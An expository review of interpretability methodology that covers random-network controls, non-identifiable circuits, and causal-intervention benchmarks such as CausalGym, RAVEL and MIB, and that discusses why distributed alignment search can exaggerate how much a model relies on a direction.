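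They also tested each circuit only on pictures from its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. Testing it on pictures of other animals would show whether it does this. The language results are more convincing because the full model and the certified circuits both got every standard test prompt right, and the certified circuits had 38 to 75% fewer edges than uncertified ones.

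### Controls with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had deliberately not corrected for running many statistical tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that explanations of neural networks are prone to similar false discoveries.

Its opening example uses the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its internal states and whether each review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, as some will by chance in many tests. A probe trained on the same states also predicted the label better than chance. A statistical correction removes the chance correlations but not the probe's success, because random layers can still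 pass on information about which words were in the sentence.

The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones, as in randomization tests for saliency maps. If b of B random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1). With 100 random networks, the results were:

- For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
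- For parts of speech, only the middle layers stood out.
- For the locations of places, probes could already recover much of the information from the embeddings (the vectors that represent words before the first layer). The final layers of Pythia-160M still did significantly better than random layers applied to the same embeddings.

The control therefore measures how much training those layers adds to information that was already in the input, and it doesn't invalidate every finding. A layer that fails to beat random networks may still be used, since the model may well rely on information that the layer simply passes along.

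The paper distinguishes four ways in which explanations fail.

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample, random seed or settings, or on uncorrected multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, someone shows that a probe can read sentiment from a state and reports that the network computes sentiment.

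More data can reduce estimation error, and random networks can expose many mismatches, but neither resolves non-identifiability. The paper illustrates this with a small model whose input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting B to 0 leaves the output equal to X, so A alone reproduces the model, and by the same reasoning so does B. Testing more inputs gives no reason to prefer either one. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because A and B are interchangeable.

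Setting A to 1 while X is 0 does help, because the model then outputs 1, whereas the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit with both. Causal scrubbing would also reject the claim that only A matters, because it replaces B's state with its states from other inputs. If X is 0 half the time, the output is then wrong in a quarter of cases.

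The two smaller circuits conflict only if each is supposed to contain everything the model uses. If the claim is just that each circuit is enough, it is true of both, as with redundant input features. In a large network, however, a researcher may not know which combination of interventions would reveal the second pathway. The two greater-than circuits with three shared edges could be a real case of this, though the measure may also be too easy to satisfy, since such different circuits have nearly the same error rate.

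### Random directions instead of learned ones

Sparse autoencoders also learn different features in different training runs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on identical data shared only about 30% of their features. A feature with a convincing label in one autoencoder may therefore have no counterpart in another.

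One control is to replace the learned directions with random ones and repeat the analysis. Chen and colleagues adopt this control from a 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues and use it in a study of fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. They recorded which features of the language model Qwen3-1.7B were active together in two layers, kept the 10,000 strongest pairs, and compared these lists before and after fine-tuning. They measured the distance between two lists as one minus their Jaccard index. The distance was 0.057 to 0.061 between the original and fine-tuned models, and 0.034 to 0.038 between fine-tuned models that differed only in their random seed. A study with only one fine-tuned model could easily attribute the whole difference to fine-tuning when part of it was due to chance.

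The change from fine-tuning was still larger than any difference between reruns. It also stood out with a random dictionary when compared with reruns of a different training method. So the finding doesn't depend on one particular autoencoder. But if random directions also reveal the change, detecting it isn't evidence that the learned directions are meaningful parts of the model.

The researchers also intervened on the features whose connections had changed. At one setting, this changed the output 3.5 times as much, by the median, as intervening on matched random features. But the effect was not reliably specific to the stage of training, so they claim only that the pattern of activity shifted, not that fine-tuning changed the model's mechanism.

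## What do causal intervention benchmarks say about competing methods?

Suppose a researcher claims that one direction in a language model's internal state encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researcher can test this directly by overwriting that direction and checking the next word. Several benchmarks score such interventions to compare methods for finding directions or circuits on the same models. A high score is good evidence that the model relies on what a method found only if the output changed because of how the model uses its own states, and a method that learns its intervention may also have learned to force the answer.

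### Copying part of a state from one sentence into another

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses pairs such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". The first is the base and the second is the source. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, copies the model's state at a chosen word and layer from the source run into the base run. If the model now prefers "are", the copied state carried information about the subject that later layers use. The swap here should change the model's prediction, unlike in causal scrubbing, which swaps states that should be interchangeable.

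A state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers and carries much more than the number of the subject, so researchers often copy only the part that lies along one direction a, a vector of length 1. If h_b and h_s are the base and source states, the new state is

h_b + (a·h_s − a·h_b) a.

Methods differ in how they choose the direction a. The difference-of-means method sets a to the average state for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones. A linear probe is trained to distinguish the two, and its learned weights are used as a. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns a by running the intervention. With the model's weights fixed, it adjusts a to minimize −Σ log p(y_s), where p(y_s) is the patched model's probability for the source sentence's next word. DAS can also learn several directions at once.

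CausalGym scores an intervention by its log odds-ratio,

log [ p(is)/p(are) · p′(are)/p′(is) ],

where p is the original model's probability on the base sentence and p′ is the patched model's. If the probabilities of "is" and "are" go from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.6, the score is log(8 · 3), or about 3.2. Zero means no effect, and there is no upper limit.

The other common score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs on which the patched model gives the answer a hypothesis predicts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with addition. The base input is 17 + 25, which requires carrying a one, and the source input is 30 + 47, which does not. If the part of the state copied from the source run into the base run holds only the carry, the patched model should answer 32 instead of 42.

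Two other benchmarks are *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), which tests whether an explanation predicts the effect of editing a text, and *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether an intervention can change one fact about a city without changing the others.

| Benchmark | What changes | What counts as success | Which methods did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | One aspect of a restaurant review | Predicting the change in a classifier's output | Most lost to a simple baseline |
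| CausalGym | One direction of the state | A large shift toward the source's next word | DAS |
| RAVEL | Part of the state for a city, person or other entity | The chosen attribute changes and the others don't | DAS trained for both |
| MIB, variables | Part of the state | The answer that a hypothesis predicts | DAS |
| MIB, circuits | Everything outside the circuit | Keeping the model's preference for the right answer | EAP-IG |

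### Predicting the effect of an edited review

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to rewrite them so that only the food, service, ambiance or noise changed. This produced 15,089 texts in all. In a simplified example, the review x, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", becomes x′, "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The effect of this change in the food on the output of a sentiment classifier N is N(x′) − N(x). An explanation method has to predict this effect without seeing the edited review, and its error is the average distance between the predicted and actual effects.

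The baseline finds a different real review that seems to have the same ratings for each aspect as the edited review, and runs the classifier on it. Abraham and colleagues found that most of the explanation methods could not beat this baseline. The methods included TCAV, which had helped participants reject a faulty model in the hospital-tag study when they had been warned. Because the baseline runs the classifier on a relevant input, this result supports the advice to query the model directly when possible.

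The edits are more natural than blanking out words, but a person who rewrites a sentence about the food may also change its length or tone. The classifier's response to those changes then counts as an effect of the food.

### Which directions change the output most?

CausalGym has 29 tasks on English grammar. Arora and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing a direction on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 400 sentence pairs for training and 100 for testing. For each layer, they took the score from the best-scoring part of the sentence, then averaged these scores over layers.

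They also ran a control task that replaced the right answers with unrelated words, with "dog" as the answer for a singular subject and "give" for a plural one. We have no reason to expect a model to compute this mapping, so finding a direction that produces it reflects the method's flexibility. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control.

| Method | Score, 1B model | Selectivity, 1B | Score, 6.9B model | Selectivity, 6.9B |
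|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means (difference between two clusters) | 2.13 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA (direction of greatest variation) | 2.07 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

(The seventh method, linear discriminant analysis, barely beat a random direction.)

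DAS had by far the largest effects at every size, but the probe was more selective in all six models with at least 160 million parameters. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training. DAS even found effects in a newly initialized model that had learned nothing about grammar. Comparing a trained network with random ones, as in the dead-salmon controls, would detect that case, but it wouldn't show how much of the effect in a trained network comes from DAS itself.

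### Requiring an effect and an invariance together

A method could do well on CausalGym by copying far too much, since the benchmark doesn't penalize it for changing other information in the model, as RAVEL does. Suppose a direction is supposed to carry a city's continent. The experimenter runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and copies in the value along that direction from a sentence about Tokyo, which should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same intervention on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". A method's RAVEL score is the average of its success rates on the first kind of test, which requires an effect, and the second, which requires invariance.

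Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama2-7B, using data about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. They evaluated each method separately on entities left out of its training data and on new prompt templates.

| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
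| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Mask, trained for both requirements | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, trained for both requirements | 60.1 | 65.6 |

If the model already answers every test prompt correctly, as Huang and colleagues generally ensured, a method that copies nothing fails every test of effect and passes every test of invariance, for an average of 50%. PCA and the sparse autoencoder therefore did no better than copying nothing, and the masks did only slightly better. Averaging lets a perfect result on one requirement make up for complete failure on the other, so it would be better to rank methods by the lower of the two success rates.

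Ordinary DAS shows why both tests are necessary. Intervening on the direction it learned for a city's continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Training it to keep the other attributes unchanged greatly reduced such side effects, but no method could fully separate country from language or latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the model itself links these attributes.

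MIB includes a version of this test alongside two-digit addition, two sets of multiple-choice questions, and indirect object identification (IOI). It compares DAS with masks trained to select the most useful neurons, principal components, or sparse-autoencoder features. The scores below are interchange intervention accuracies in percent, averaged over layers.

| What the method copies | City's continent, Gemma-2 | Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 | Carried one, Llama-3.1 |
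|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 75 | 77 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 63 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 63 | 52 | 37 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 64 | 51 | 38 |
| The whole state | 48 | 44 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS is the best method and that sparse-autoencoder features are no better than plain neurons. Their autoencoder results are a little worse than that, because the features had a lower average than neurons in all 16 comparisons that include both.

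DAS's lead is less consistent. If we judge methods by their best layer instead of the average, the neuron mask beats DAS at locating Gemma-2's answers to easy science questions, 99% to 94%, and copying the whole state reaches 100%. None of the methods found convincing evidence that the models carry a one when they add. Results for Gemma-2 were at chance, and those for Llama-3.1 showed only faint signs of success. The models may add in some other way, in which case a low score is correct.

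### Circuits that outperform the model

MIB's other track evaluates circuits. The experimenter keeps the circuit's edges and replaces everything else with states from an altered prompt. If m is the difference between the logits of the right answer and the altered prompt's answer, a circuit C recovers the share

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full model and ∅ the model with every component replaced.

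Suppose these differences are 0 for ∅, 5 for the full model and 6 for the circuit. Then f is 1.2, so the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the model, presumably because it leaves out components that oppose that answer. Whether this is good depends on the purpose. MIB's performance ratio averages f over circuits of different sizes, so an f of 1.2 raises the score more than an f of 1. The circuit-model distance, unlike the ratio, measures whether the circuit behaves like the model. It averages |1 − f|, so 1.2 and 0.8 count as equally far off.

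EAP-IG, the gradient-based method whose circuits varied so much under resampling, was the best method on average by both measures. On the IOI task in GPT-2, its circuits had a distance of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Its performance ratio on the same task was 1.85 in GPT-2 and 3.20 in Gemma-2, which means that many of these circuits far outperform the model they are supposed to explain.

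Mueller and colleagues trained MIB's fifth model to contain a known IOI circuit, so each method's results can be checked against it. They measured how often each method ranked an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it, where guessing gives 0.5. Two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81. Exact patching of each edge scored only 0.28, although it directly measures what the faster methods estimate. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and they point out that the effect of replacing one edge may not predict the effect of replacing many together.

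In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to compete on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and another team entered two for finding variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports notable gains on both tracks.

One team averaged the edge scores of four methods. For IOI in GPT-2, this ensemble had a performance ratio of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Both had a distance of 0.03 from the model, so the ensemble exceeded the model's performance by more without matching the model more closely.

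Another team used stability to choose edges. They resampled the training prompts, recomputed the scores and discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples. Compared with the version of EAP-IG that averages gradients over inputs, their circuits were closer to the model in three combinations of task and model, equally close in three, and further away in three. Most of these differences were 0.01, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 the distance rose from 0.14 to 0.45. The performance ratio improved in seven of the nine combinations. The team also changed two other steps of the selection, so we can't tell how much discarding the unstable edges contributed. These results weakly support the idea that stable parts of an explanation are more likely to be faithful.

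### A learned part can do more than the whole state

CausalGym also reports the effect of copying the whole state. DAS usually beats whole-state copying, even though the whole state contains the part that DAS copies. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this happens.

Suppose a state has only two numbers. Changing "author" to "authors" raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the change is Δ = (1, 0). Raising either number by 1 raises the log odds of "are" over "is" by 1, so the gradient is w = (1, 1). Copying along a direction d of length 1 moves the state by (d·Δ)d and changes the log odds by (d·Δ)(w·d).

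| What is copied | Movement of the state | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The rest, along (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The part along (0.924, 0.383) has a larger effect than the whole because it raises the second number, which is the same in both sentences. The rest lowers that number by the same amount. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, ignoring curvature, the effects of perpendicular parts always add up to the effect of the whole. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect will favor such a part. In this example, the largest possible effect is 1.207, from the direction halfway between Δ and w.

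The experiments covered 90 tasks and 14 models. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire input. The directions DAS learned there had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When the researchers instead trained the same initial directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the result was typically within 3% of it, so most of the excess came from DAS's training objective.

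Earlier in the network, DAS had a larger effect than swapping in the whole state from the other sentence at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of task, model, layer and part of the sentence. Much of that excess depended on attention. Changing a word's state along a learned direction can make the model attend to that word more than swapping the word's whole state does.

When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs in CausalGym's agreement tasks so that only the subject's number changed, DAS still exceeded the whole state in all 84 cases. The two subjects in the original pairs could also be different nouns, such as "senators" and "minister", which made it plausible that the whole state contained a second feature opposing the first and that DAS correctly left it out.

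That answers the objection for noun changes, but in other cases a model can have real features that push the output in opposite directions. Suppose an input change raises two numbers by 1 each, and the output is the first minus half the second. Copying the whole state raises the output by 0.5, while copying only the first number raises it by 1. The increase of 1 correctly describes the model's reliance on the first number. An effect larger than the whole state's is therefore only a warning, and checking it still requires inputs that change one feature without the other.

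### Correcting CausalGym and checking a learned effect

In CausalGym's published results, DAS typically scores 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as copying the whole state, depending on model size. The other methods score higher than copying the whole state in only 112 of 1,740 comparisons.

Part of the gap between methods came from a programming error. CausalGym's code swapped the word positions for the base and source sentences. This does no harm when the positions are the same, as they are in ten tasks, but in the other 19 the code sometimes read the wrong word or even padding. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran those 19 tasks on the five smallest Pythia models with the positions corrected. Depending on model size, the median scores relative to the whole state were:

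| Method | Score relative to the whole state |
|---|---|
| DAS | 1.9 to 3.7 |
| Linear probes | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Difference of means | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| PCA and k-means | 0.12 to 0.36 |

DAS still had the largest effect on every task. But if the goal is to reproduce what the model does when its own state changes, the probe and the difference of means do this almost exactly, without using the model's output.

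Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned effect:

1. Copy the whole state at the same place and measure the effect. Also measure how much this state adds when copied together with one other part of the sentence, and use whichever setting gave the larger effect on the training pairs.
2. Divide the learned effect by this amount. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about this place in the network.
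3. If the whole state has no clear positive effect, don't take a learned effect as evidence that the model uses this place.

They also recommend repeating the intervention with the attention weights held at their original values, to see how much of the effect depends on attention.

One example is the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", where each effect is divided by the effect of replacing the whole review. At "sweet" in layer 8, DAS had an effect of 0.53 and the whole state 0.54. At "cherished" in layer 10, DAS had an effect of 0.86 and the whole state only about 0.10. When attention was held fixed, DAS's effect at "cherished" fell to 0.09. DAS effects alone would have made "cherished" look more important than "sweet".

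The check compares only effect sizes, so it can't confirm that a direction is the right one. A direction unrelated to the subject's number could pass because its effect is small. Interchange intervention accuracy can also hide an effect that is too large, because once copying the whole state gives the right answer on every pair, a larger effect can't raise the score.

### Dormant pathways

The excess is harder to interpret when copying the whole state has no effect. In the two-number example, suppose the output depends only on the second number, so w = (0, 1). The input changes only the first number, so copying the whole state leaves the output unchanged. Copying only along the direction halfway between the two axes still raises the output by 0.5.

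In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. The learned direction mixes a disconnected part, which changes with the input but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant part, which can affect the output but normally stays the same. Because the disconnected part differs between the two sentences, copying the value along the mixed direction also changes the dormant part. In their IOI experiment, copying along one such direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the whole output of the same layer did not reduce it.

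Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that these effects can be meaningful. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote them as saying that well-supported cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

The two sides are partly answering different questions. If changing the dormant number changes the output, the model relies on that number in the sense that it responds to the intervention. But the number is the same for both sentences, so it can't explain why the model answers them differently. The mixed direction does not carry the subject's grammatical number from the input to the output. To support the claim of a latent structure, someone could look for natural inputs that change the dormant part and check whether the output changes too.

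A direction with a larger effect than the whole state isn't necessarily illusory. Makelov and colleagues consider another of their IOI directions largely faithful to the model's computation, and its effect was also larger than the whole state's (140.7% against 123.6%).

### Alignment maps that can fit any network

DAS, probes and differences of means all assume that models store features along straight directions. A more flexible map could find features stored in other ways. One BlackboxNLP entry added a small neural network to DAS, and another added a single nonlinear function. On Llama-3.1, the single function raised the average accuracy for a city's country from 58% to 70%. It did not help with carrying a one, where it scored 53% and DAS scored 54%.

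Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show why such gains should be interpreted cautiously. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm, and such maps fit even networks with random weights. Suppose, for example, that every sentence produces a different internal state. A sufficiently flexible map can identify each state, compute the algorithm's answer, and return a state that makes the network give that answer. The perfect accuracy then reveals nothing about how the network works, because the map has done the computation.

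Restricting the map to straight directions prevents this extreme case, but then a low score may only mean that the model stores the feature in a curved form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Arad and colleagues warn that the nonlinear entries may have learned the variable themselves, and they call for more controls. The excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found shows that straight directions aren't completely safe either.

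### Which rankings survive?

These objections don't affect CEBaB's result, because the experimenters edited the text rather than training an intervention on the model's state. Most of the methods it tested did worse than running the classifier on a similar review.

On CausalGym, DAS is still the best method for changing the output, but this no longer shows that it is best at finding what the model uses. The corrected results favor the probe and the difference of means for that purpose, and both still score well above PCA and k-means.

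RAVEL's invariance requirement keeps a method from winning through the size of its effect alone, because pushing the model harder toward "Asia" doesn't help it keep answering "French". DAS trained for both requirements is the most convincing winner on this benchmark, but it may still exaggerate how strongly the model uses a direction. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained ordinary DAS on RAVEL's tasks and found 224 cases where some single direction could have a larger effect than replacing the whole input. In 223 of them, DAS had a larger effect on held-out prompts.

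DAS's lead over neuron masks on MIB is less certain. Patching with a mask can score higher than patching the whole state, because the mask can leave out neurons that make the expected answer less likely. But only DAS can change a neuron's activation when it is the same in both runs, and the published accuracies don't show how much of DAS's lead comes from this ability.

The finding on sparse autoencoders is more secure, since Mueller and colleagues selected neurons and autoencoder features with the same kind of trained mask. It covers publicly available autoencoders for two models and a handful of concepts chosen in advance. The features might still help researchers discover concepts nobody thought to test.

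EAP-IG outperforms random circuits on both the distance measure and the model with a known circuit. Its advantage over simpler gradient methods is less clear, because one of them scored 0.78 on the known circuit, between the two versions of EAP-IG. The ensemble's higher performance ratio doesn't show that its circuits explain the model better. The gains from nonlinear maps in the shared task are the least certain, and a natural first control would be to train the same maps on a network with random weights.
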